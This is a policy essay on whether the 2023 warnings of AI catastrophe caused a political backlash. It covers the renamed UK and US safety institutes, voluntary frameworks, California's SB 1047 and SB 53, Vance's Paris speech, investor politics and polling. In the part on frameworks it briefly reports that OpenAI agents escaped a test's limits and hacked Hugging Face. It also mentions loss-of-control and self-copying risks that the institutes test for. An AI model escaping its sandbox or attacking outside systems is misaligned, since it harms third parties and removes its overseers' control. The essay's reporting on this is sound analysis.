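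A convenient belief can still be sincere, and it can influence policy even if it is false. In the catastrophic version of the table, A races if it expects B to race, even if that expectation is wrong. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States, but that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, American politicians may have been racing an opponent that had not started, and their actions could lead China to start. At the United Nations in July 2023, China's ambassador was already accusing "a certain developed country" of obstructing other countries' technology.

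The belief in a race with China also persisted beyond 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump shelved a plan for voluntary testing in May 2026 because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. That July, Sacks cited the Chinese model Kimi K3 to make a similar argument against regulation (Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026)).

But Biden also believed that America was in a race with China. In his farewell address, he said that America, not China, must lead the world in AI, and that AI could create new threats without safeguards. He had restricted China's access to chips while asking American companies to report their safety tests. Trump's officials faced the same competition and decided that the reports were too great a burden. DeepSeek strengthened their argument for that decision, but they already had a low opinion of the safeguards.

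## The view that the turn was shallow

All of these explanations assume that governments moved a long way from AI safety. Some observers think governments mostly changed their vocabulary, and that people kept working on catastrophic risk under other names. If so, there was much less of a turn for a backlash to explain. The institutes that Britain and the United States announced in November 2023 are a good test, because both were renamed within four months of the Paris summit.

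### Britain's institute after the new name

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He promised in the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that its work "won't change". But the release also ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech, which was a change, at least on paper.

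The institute's original mission, set out in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Ministers expected it to test models for dangerous skills such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks, for effects on society (including bias and discrimination), for weak safeguards, and for abilities that might lead to loss of control, such as deceiving people or copying themselves. Kyle dropped part of the work on society and kept the rest. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain could not safely ignore this.

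The British government kept loss of control and dropped bias, which is hard to reconcile with the backlash claim. If talk of extinction had embarrassed the government, we would expect it to do the reverse, since many critics of the 2023 warnings thought bias more important. MacCarthy thought the government was fitting the name to what the staff already did, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also said the focus had been on security from the start. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) provides some independent support, since it was already reporting complaints in October 2024 that such institutes were too specialised and might neglect fairness and bias. Even so, the new name suggests that "safety" had acquired some of the bad associations MacCarthy described.

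The AI Now Institute (2025), an American research group critical of large technology companies, had a different worry, that Britain was turning its attention to military and security uses of AI. It drew this conclusion from the AI Security Institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory.

The testing continued. In late 2024 the British and American institutes had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credited the British body, the AI Security Institute, with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release. The institute has also studied how AI persuades people and measured how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking. It put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

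The AI Security Institute also kept working on loss of control. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, published by Westminster Brief, a peer quoted the institute's warning of a possible "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems". That November, its directors sent the prime minister the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. This warning is stronger than anything about control in the Bletchley Declaration.

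The government also planned to give the institute far more money than it had first set aside. The AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, had two dozen researchers a few months after its launch, and Araujo and colleagues put its funding in 2024 at £100 million until 2030. By October 2025, the government planned to spend £66 million on it that financial year and £60 million in each of the next four, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DSIT Research and Development (R&D) plans to 2029/2030* (2025). The cut after the first year is small, though inflation will make it larger in real terms.

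In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, equal to two years of the planned budget (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). By then OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had been involved in security incidents during testing, so the increase is weak evidence of what ministers thought in 2025.

But the institute has never had legal power, so it can't make a company hand over a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warned that its access was under threat. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. In Britain, the turn left the institute intact but delayed the Labour bill that would have secured its access.

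### America's institute after the new name

The American institute was much smaller, with $10 million and about a dozen staff in 2024. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025).

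The tasks Lutnick gave the centre were milder than his complaint. It would stay inside NIST, the federal standards agency, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified tests for risks to national security. Lutnick told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biden had included the same dangers in his 2023 order, along with models that evade human control, which Lutnick left out. Lutnick may have chosen the word "demonstrable" to exclude them. He did want the centre to look for backdoors and other covert behaviour, but in adversaries' systems.

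Lutnick also gave the centre work that no safety institute would have chosen. He asked it to assess international competition in AI and to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. In September 2025 it published tests of DeepSeek's models, which found them less capable than American ones and easier to hijack. These were real security tests, and they were also useful in a trade rivalry.

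American commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Chris MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, treated the new centre as a continuation of the institute's "core mission" (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw "a deeper change in national priorities", away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards speed and competitiveness.

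I both cases the evidence is partial, but Carvao seems closer to the truth about purpose and MacKenzie about testing.

Republicans evidently wanted to keep the centre. In June 2026 the Republican-led House Science Committee (2026) drafted a bill to establish it in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The centre also took on a new testing role that year.

### The promises made at Seoul

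Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul and four more joined later, so twenty had committed to publishing a safety framework. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, written the week of the summit, the forecaster Peter Wildeford welcomed new frameworks from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI. He judged that a voluntary commitment now covered every top company investing billions in AI. Mistral, a French company, had signed at Seoul but published no framework in time for the Paris summit, and Wildeford complained that nobody seemed to care.

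By the end of 2025, at least twelve of the twenty had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. These include nearly all the leading American developers, but at least twelve of twenty is still a poor result for a promise due in February.

Publishing a framework is also easier than making it work. Wildeford thought most of the frameworks lacked clear thresholds, a reliable way to tell when a model had crossed them, and a plan for what to do then. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI had a published framework at the time. That September, in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still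 sufficient.

The governments did worse than the companies, because the Paris statement contained none of the risk thresholds their ministers had promised to work on.

Bengio's scientific review, the International AI Safety Report, did continue. The first full edition, written by about a hundred experts and backed by some thirty countries, came out in January 2025. Bengio's team published two shorter updates that autumn and a second full edition in February 2026, just before the Delhi summit. These publications still covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But the United States, which had backed the first edition, did not back the second.

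### Rules adopted after Paris

The best evidence that the turn was shallow is that lawmakers passed more rules on catastrophic risk in the year after Paris than in the year before.

| Rule | Date | Scope | A core duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU code of practice for general-purpose AI** | Published 10 July 2025 | The safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the EU presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Write and follow a safety framework, and report each model's risks to the EU's AI Office |
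| **SB 53, California** | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it |
| **RAISE Act, New York** | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models, much as in California | Report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours |

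Signing the European code is optional, but the AI Act binds companies either way, and signing is a convenient way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. By signing, Mistral agreed to write the kind of framework it had earlier volunteered to produce but failed to. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) notes that the code's drafters built on commitments from the earlier summits.

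California's legislators did something similar. SB 53 requires less than SB 1047, the bill that failed in 2024, but it turns the central Seoul promise into a legal duty for the largest developers. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The legislators included incidents in which a model evades its developer's control, so they were evidently still willing to write one of the warnings of 2023 into law.

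But none of these rules came from the Trump administration or the British government. The European code fills in the details of an Act that negotiators had agreed on in December 2023, and California and New York both have Democratic governors. The rules are good evidence that the turn was less widespread than it looked at the Paris summit, but they do little to show that it was shallow in Washington.

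### The case that the retreat was real

Kraus (2025) makes the opposing case in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare. He found that the G7 leaders' 2025 statement on AI and prosperity never used the word "safety". The leaders worried about power grids and about people missing out on the technology, but did not mention deepfake fraud or biological threats. The G7's 2023 code of conduct had asked companies to test for biological dangers and for models that copy themselves.

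Kraus found the same change elsewhere. At the Munich Security Conference in 2024, leading AI companies promised to limit AI's risks to elections. The pledge expired at the end of that year, and nobody at the 2025 conference tried to replace it. NATO's 2024 strategy had a section on misuse of AI. In 2025, however, the alliance published a plan to adopt new technologies within 24 months of identifying a need, and accepted some procedural risk in order to move faster.

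Most of this evidence concerns language, and on the shallow view language is what changed. A G7 statement would not stop anyone from building a bioweapon, whatever its theme. Kraus also listed work that continued, including joint tests by several safety institutes, but considered it increasingly the exception. His case was strongest when he made it, in August 2025, because the California and New York laws had not yet taken effect.

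The lack of new commitments in Paris was a more practical loss. Velasco and colleagues credit the summits' regular schedule with turning discussions into firm commitments. Wildeford similarly argued that companies are unlikely to invest more in safety without public pressure, and that governments use summits to tell companies what they want. France set no further deadline, so the Paris summit did not renew the pressure that had produced the frameworks that appeared just before it.

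The American government also tried to remove the rules that the shallow view relies on. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Kraus thought it significant that Jared Polis, the Colorado governor who had signed one of the main state laws in 2024, now supported a federal moratorium. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, though many senators were concerned about children, musicians and states' rights, and few about catastrophe. In December Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week later, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

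France's change of position is even harder to attribute to vocabulary. Kraus points out that France itself had proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models about eighteen months before it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. It had reversed its position on the substance of a law by November 2023. ChatGPT's release, Mistral's founding and both open letters came between the two positions. Kraus attributes the reversal to Mistral, citing Cédric O's warning that the cost of complying with the Act could kill the company. The dates fit his explanation and a reaction to the letters equally well.

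## What Vance's speech objected to, and where the objections came from

Kraus attributed France's change of mind to one company's interests. Vance's position needs a fuller explanation, because he was the leader in Paris who dismissed AI safety by name. If the warnings of 2023 provoked him or people he listened to, there should be some sign of it in his speech or in what he said before he took office. His complaints about large technology companies are such a sign.

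### What Vance said in Paris

Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes and made four main points: American AI would remain the world's standard, excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI must stay free of ideological bias and censorship, and it should create jobs for American workers. None was about catastrophe. He used the word "safety" five times, in four of his ninety-five sentences, and did not mention extinction, loss of control or biological weapons. He used the word "risk" three times, in calling conferences like the one he was addressing too risk-averse, mentioning European fines, and praising innovators for taking risks.

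| Target | Vance's complaint | Bearing on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Excessive regulation** | It could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" | Indirect, since safety rules are one kind of regulation |
| **Rules that favour established firms** | Incumbents ask for safety regulation, perhaps for their own benefit | Indirect, since heads of leading AI firms signed the extinction statement |
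| **Ideological bias and censorship** | Image generators depicted George Washington as black | None |
| **European digital law** | It polices "so-called misinformation" and burdens small firms | None |
| **Authoritarian governments** | They use AI for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence | Some, since he spoke of capabilities "that threaten all of our people" |
| **Fear about jobs** | Industry leaders who talk of replacing workers "miss the point" | None |
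| **Energy policy** | America's friends are driving reliable power off their grids | None |

Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety, which "was the title of the conference a couple of ...". He was declining to discuss the theme of the Bletchley summit, and he presumably knew what its hosts had worried about, but he did not accuse them of exaggerating. His harshest remark, that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, comes in a passage about power plants and chip factories. His main complaint there is that allies are losing the industry that AI needs.

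Vance came closest to discussing catastrophe at the end of the speech. The day before, his hosts had let him hold a sword that belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette. He described such weapons as "dangerous in the wrong hands" but tools for liberty in the right ones. He put AI among the things people might consider dangerous, and said that holding back would put at risk what Lafayette and the American founders began. In this comparison somebody always holds the weapon, so it does not address an AI system that nobody controls. He then conceded that not all "concerns about safety go out the window", but said that "focus matters".

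American commentators who liked the speech disagreed about its target. In R Street Institute's *Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit*, Adam Thierer contrasted it with earlier summits, whose tone he called "pessimistic and foreboding". R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* presented it as a rejection of Europe's precautionary regulation. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, thought Vance was criticising the European Union, big technology companies and the Chinese Communist Party. Thierer's reading would best support the claim that warnings of catastrophe caused a backlash, because he describes a reaction to the mood of Bletchley, but Hodges's list better matches what Vance talked about.

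### Complaints with other origins

Several of these complaints would have existed even if nobody had signed a letter in 2023. The complaint about bias goes back to early 2024, when Google's Gemini depicted Vikings and America's founding fathers as black, and Google took the model offline amid the uproar. *J.D. Vance, the Tech Oligarchs’ Populist* (Wright, 2024) reports that Vance thought open models were "the answer" because people of any politics could adapt them.

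Vance had objected to social media companies on similar grounds. According to Roll Call, he complained that people were losing access to modern communication for holding the wrong political views, referring to companies' removal of posts about Covid vaccines and elections. This suggests that the phrase "AI safety" may have made him think of content moderation, as we would expect from Landau-Taylor's account of the phrase.

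The European laws he attacked are also older than the warnings. The EU's privacy regulation has applied since 2018, and the Digital Services Act became law in 2022. His dislike of large technology companies was well established too. In *Who Has JD Vance’s Ear on AI and Should We Be Concerned*, a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, Sexton (2024) notes that Vance had called for breaking up Google. Vance also supported the Biden administration's antitrust cases more warmly than many Democrats did.

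Vance's remaining objections, his complaint about excessive regulation and his suspicion of the companies that ask for it, are both connected to the events of 2023.

### Licences, open models and regulatory capture

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create a federal agency to license AI projects above a certain level of capability. Two weeks later he signed the extinction statement. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a plan for AI law that included licences for developers of advanced general-purpose models.

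Some safety researchers also wanted limits on open models, because a developer cannot recall the copies after discovering that a model is dangerous. Wright reported in July 2024 that some experts thought the government should stop Meta from openly releasing its next Llama model, and that more experts wanted to restrict the generation after that.

These proposals threatened people who were able to oppose them. A large company can absorb the cost of applying for a licence much more easily than a start-up can. Morgan Reed, who represents small app developers, made this argument at a U.S. Senate hearing on 11 July 2024 (*Senate Hearing 118-732*). He predicted that the companies with the most lawyers would win, rather than those with the best technology, and that the market would end up with "three, four, maybe five competitors".

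This is the regulatory-capture argument that Cruz and the French commission also made. It appeals to opponents of regulation because it works whether or not the warnings are true: they only have to point out who is giving them. The company heads who signed the extinction statement lent it some authority, but to a suspicious reader their signatures looked like a request for protection from competition.

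Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Netscape and now helps run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was one such reader. In June 2023, a week after the extinction statement, he published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, in which he called the fear of AI a moral panic. He said some of the people spreading it were true believers and others were executives who hoped regulation would protect them from start-ups and open-source rivals.

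Open-source developers also organised. On 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement in which researchers including Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng defended open models and warned that the wrong kind of regulation would concentrate power.

The warnings and the proposals that came with them met organised opposition within months, but it is less clear that they created the opponents. Andreessen sat on the board of Meta, which released its models openly, and in December 2023 his firm led an investment in Mistral, which did the same. He would probably have fought licences and limits on open models whatever the reason given for them.

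Investors on the other side had interests too. *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024) describes a public quarrel in which Vinod Khosla asked Andreessen whether he would have open-sourced the Manhattan Project. Khosla had invested in OpenAI, which kept its best models closed.

### The fight over SB 1047

In California, the same opponents fought a specific bill, SB 1047, which Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced in February 2024. Its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group that had organised the extinction statement.

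In its final form the bill covered models that cost over $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. They would not have needed a licence, but the attorney general could have sued developers who failed to comply.

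Open-source developers worried about the shutdown duty and about liability for what strangers did with modified copies of their models. Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, Google and OpenAI campaigned against the bill. In response, Wiener limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer still controlled, made anyone who spent over $10 million modifying a covered model responsible for the result, and dropped a proposed new state agency. Anthropic, which had asked for some of the changes, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Hinton, Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill.

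This list of opponents fits poorly with the regulatory-capture argument. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a bill that exempted nearly everyone else, which they should have welcomed if safety rules protect established companies. Investors who suspected big companies of wanting such rules opposed it too. OpenAI said it preferred federal regulation, perhaps because it hoped federal rules would suit it better. But the simpler explanation seems to be that large companies dislike rules that bind them, and that their leaders risked little by asking for regulation in 2023, when no bill existed.

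Some prominent opponents were Democrats. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained to Wiener that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrable ones such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. She and seven other Democratic members of Congress from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it if it passed. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it well-intentioned but ill informed. Lofgren had local reasons to be cautious because she represented part of Silicon Valley, but she objected to the framing itself and wanted other kinds of AI regulation.

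Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, though he agreed in his veto message that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill would give people a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones. He also objected that it took no account of whether people used a model in high-risk settings. He signed SB 53 a year later.

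Leicht thought the campaign had left the bill's opponents better organised, and they resemble the army that Clark had warned about a few months earlier. But there is no clear link between SB 1047 and the Paris speech. Vance did not mention the bill in Paris or at the Senate hearing in July 2024, and the Democrats who opposed it were unlikely to influence him. If the fight affected him at all, it was through the investors.

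### Why Andreessen backed Trump

Andreessen supported Democratic presidential candidates from Bill Clinton in 1996 to Hillary Clinton in 2016, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. In 2024 he gave at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump. He has explained this decision several times, and his emphasis has changed.

Andreessen and Horowitz first gave their reasons on a podcast in July 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the three main ones were taxes, AI and cryptocurrency. Andreessen called Biden's proposal to tax unrealised capital gains "the final straw". On AI, he said Biden's executive order would create "an OPEC of AI", a reference to the oil producers' cartel. This overstated the order, which required reports but not licences.

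Andreessen also described an alarming conversation at the White House. He had argued that controlling AI might mean banning some kinds of mathematics. By his account, officials replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era and could do the same to mathematics.

After the election, Marc Andreessen put AI first among his reasons for endorsing Trump. In a November 2024 clip quoted in Power Line's *Is it still a conspiracy theory if it's true* (2024), the podcaster Joe Rogan asks him what one does after a meeting like the one he had with Biden administration officials. Andreessen answers, "You endorse Donald Trump." TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) reports that in December he called his meetings with officials that May "absolutely horrifying" and said they left him "very scared". He came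 away believing that the officials wanted to control AI through two or three large companies and use regulation to shut out everyone else.

In TechCrunch's *Sam Altman disputes Marc Andreessen's description of AI meetings with Biden administration*, Altman says that OpenAI met the administration together with other companies, but that nobody there proposed letting only a few of them build AI. Altman would have benefited from such a plan, so his denial does not settle whether officials proposed it. Even the conservative blogger at Power Line, who thought Andreessen was obviously smart, could not tell from the Rogan interview whether any official had laid out the plan Andreessen described.

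The officials may have been thinking of catastrophe when they talked about nuclear secrets, since that is the usual point of the comparison. If so, the warnings of 2023 indirectly helped to alarm Andreessen. But when he explained his fears, he talked about political control. In a New York Times interview quoted by Mind Matters, he said that the government had used "raw authoritarian administrative power" against cryptocurrency and was preparing to treat AI the same way, to suppress hate speech and misinformation. UnHerd (2024) reported that he thought censorship of AI might be a million times more dangerous than censorship of social media.

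Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* offers a less flattering explanation: the two investors wanted access and power. On the July podcast they complained that they had met Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary, but not Biden. They had also asked at least half a dozen times to see Gary Gensler, the financial regulator who was pursuing cryptocurrency companies.

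By Andreessen's own account, fear of AI regulation helped move him to support Trump, along with concerns about taxes and cryptocurrency. It is plausible but unproven that talk of human extinction also influenced him.

### From the investors to Vance

Vance's personal ties to these investors are well documented. He heard Peter Thiel speak at Yale in 2011, later worked for him in San Francisco, and then started his own venture capital firm, Narya, with Thiel's help. Sexton lists Andreessen and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, among Narya's investors. Thiel introduced Vance to David Sacks in 2021, and Sacks donated and raised money for him. Thiel and Andreessen both lobbied for Trump to choose Vance as his running mate.

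Four days before Trump did so, Vance took part in the Senate hearing at which Reed testified. According to the U.S. Senate record, he said he worried about several issues as AI developed, such as chatbots that help predators reach children. But he feared that this "legitimate concern" was being used to justify premature rules that would entrench existing technology giants. He had noticed that chief executives, especially of larger companies, came to Congress to "talk about the terrible safety dangers of this new technology" and demand quick regulation. He thought rules made "under duress from the current incumbents" would benefit them and not consumers.

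Seven months later Vance made nearly the same argument in Paris, when he said that leaders should be suspicious if "a massive incumbent" asks them for safety regulations.

Vance's own words here give the backlash claim some support. Altman and Amodei, who both signed the extinction statement, had given the Senate similar warnings in 2023. Vance was already reacting to executives who sounded like them before he became vice president, and he carried the objection into office. He had also distrusted large technology companies for years, so a request from them was likely to make him suspicious whatever reason they gave.

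Vance may have learned the argument from his backers. In Paris he promised a level playing field for "big tech, little tech and all other developers". Andreessen and Horowitz had published a manifesto called *The Little Tech Agenda* on 5 July 2024, six days before the Senate hearing. The shared phrase doesn't prove that he got the argument from them, because other Republicans were making the same case by then. At the hearing, Senator Eric Schmitt accused Biden's administration and big technology companies of an "unholy alliance" to crowd out competitors.

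Vance's backers also disagreed with one another about AI. Hinton, interviewed in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, says Schmidt recognises that AI could be really dangerous. Musk supported both Vance and SB 1047. The investors may have favoured Vance because he already agreed with them. The claim that Vance got his view of regulation from Andreessen, Thiel or Sacks is plausible, more so than most such claims about politicians and donors, but nobody has documented it.

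### Warnings, rules and messengers

A person can reject a warning, the rules proposed in response, or the people who give it, without objecting to the other two. At the July hearing, for example, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute recalled the excitement over "fantastical Terminator like scenarios" after ChatGPT's release and said she had been more worried about "the most effective spam generator" in history. Yet she wanted much stricter regulation, with regulators rather than companies deciding how to test AI systems.

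Senator John Thune, a Republican, opposed licensing but had co-written a bill that would set safety rules for the highest-risk uses of AI. His position does not fit a simple story in which people who disliked talk of catastrophe also disliked regulation.

Trump seems to have believed the warnings, at least for a while. In February 2024 he called AI perhaps "the most dangerous thing out there". Wright noticed a change after investors friendly to Vance firmly backed Trump. Horowitz recalled Trump saying over dinner that AI was very scary, "but we absolutely have to win", because otherwise China would. Trump still found AI frightening, but he now treated the danger as a reason to hurry.

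Vance was hostile mainly to the rules and to the companies that asked for them. He barely discussed whether the warnings were true. He also did not oppose all regulation of technology. Axios' *Where JD Vance stands on tech policy* (2024) notes that he co-sponsored the Kids Online Safety Act.

This matters for the backlash claim because its proponents disagree about what went wrong. Vance's complaints fit Clark's account of overreaching demands fairly well, but the Paris speech shows no sign of the embarrassment that MacCarthy described. Gentler warnings about extinction would have done little to reassure Vance if the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had still been asking for regulation.

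### "Doomers" as a useful enemy

After the Paris summit, American officials became much more open in attacking the people who gave the warnings. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, Sacks said, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." Obsolete reports that Sriram Krishnan, another technology investor who had become a White House adviser, said the idea of imminent AGI (AI that can do whatever people can do) had been "a distraction and harmful". AI progress in 2026 soon made both statements look premature.

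That November Sacks went further and blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's distrust of AI. According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), he was relying on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk. She traced more than $1 billion of their money to a few donors, above all Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Sacks cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China but 39 per cent of Americans thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and he attributed the American result to "propaganda money".

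Open Philanthropy replied that it supported nonpartisan work and that leaders of both parties recognised the risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about the movement behind much of this funding, told Roytburg that the groups were more fragmented than Sacks supposed. He added that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not what the billionaires talk about. If he is right, the donors' money can't explain much of the distrust.

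Sacks was clearly hostile to the people who gave the warnings, but it is less clear that they provoked his opposition to regulation. He was an investor who wanted light rules, and by late 2025 he had to explain why so many Americans disliked a technology that his administration was promoting. It was more convenient for him to blame a conspiracy of rich pessimists than fear of unemployment. Sexton's short profile from October 2024 described his complaints about social media bans and his enthusiasm for cryptocurrency but no complaint about doomers, though it may have left that out. Still, what looks like a reaction may be older opposition, as Bishin and colleagues concluded about Iowa.

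Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, led the American delegation to the Delhi summit in February 2026. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he welcomed the change in the summits' names from "safety" to "action" to "impact", although he suspected it was mostly cosmetic. He complained that too many international meetings still had "a general atmosphere of fear", and that a focus on "speculative risks" held back competition and developing countries. This complaint could easily refer to the warnings of 2023, but his examples of "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" were climate and equity, which the people who warned of extinction had hardly mentioned.

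In Delhi, Kratsios also repeated Vance's argument that a focus on safety "entrenches incumbents". A few minutes earlier he had boasted that America's four largest AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure that year, and that the country's biggest AI and chip companies were each worth more than the whole of London's main share index. Vance may well have been sincere when he worried about incumbents in 2024, but Kratsios later made the same argument in a speech that also celebrated them.

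## Whether the warnings cost AI safety public support

One version of the backlash claim is that talk of extinction put ordinary people off AI safety and politicians noticed. Sacks complained of nearly the reverse, that rich pessimists had turned Americans against AI. If the backlash claim is right, public support for caution should have fallen between the spring of 2023 and the Paris summit in February 2025. There is little sign that it did, although the available polls did not ask exactly the right question throughout that period.

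### How worried Americans were

The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, has asked Americans every year since 2021 how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. The results below come from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
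| **2021** | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| **December 2022** | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| **Summer 2023** | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| **August 2024** | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| **June 2025** | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| **June 2026** | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The only large change is the 14-point jump after December 2022, a date taken from *Concerns About Artificial Intelligence on the Rise* by America's New Majority Project. ChatGPT became popular and both open letters appeared during that period, so either could have contributed. The figure barely moved afterwards. The 2024 and 2025 surveys each had more than 5,000 respondents, but even in polls that large, a change of a point or two may be chance.

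The question is about AI in general, though, and some people probably answer it with their jobs in mind. The share of Americans who expected AI to leave fewer jobs over the next twenty years rose from 64 per cent in 2024 to 71 per cent by June 2026. A steady total could therefore hide a loss of interest in catastrophe. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction don't work, so such a loss would have supported their argument. But they found that about 60 per cent of people in various polls were worried about losing control of AI, and that this share was steady. They add that some other polls suggested a decline in concern about AI's harms.

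In 2023 the public seemed to favour drastic measures. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) cites YouGov polling in which 82 per cent of respondents preferred to slow down AI development and 78 per cent supported a "global watchdog". But the paper takes these figures from two advocacy groups, one of them Miotti and Wasil's own, and the wording of the questions may have raised support. In February 2026 Pew asked 5,119 adults a more neutral question about the pace of AI, and 63 per cent thought it was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). The two results can't be compared directly, but three years of warnings had clearly not made Americans want faster progress.

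### Regulation and the two parties

Pew Research Center's *What the data says about Americans' views of artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that both Democrats and Republicans worried more about too little regulation of chatbots than too much. In August 2024, Pew asked about AI instead of chatbots, so the two surveys don't establish a trend. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that about six in ten adults in the later survey were more worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. The figure was 64 per cent among Democrats and 55 per cent among Republicans, whose party had promised to repeal Biden's order a month before the survey.

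Republicans did become less worried about AI. Between 2023 and June 2025, the share who were more concerned than excited fell nine points to 50 per cent, while the share among Democrats rose from 46 to 51 per cent (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). The Republican drop is the nearest thing in the polls to a public backlash. However, Trump returned to office during this period, and Republicans may simply have worried less once their own party was in power.

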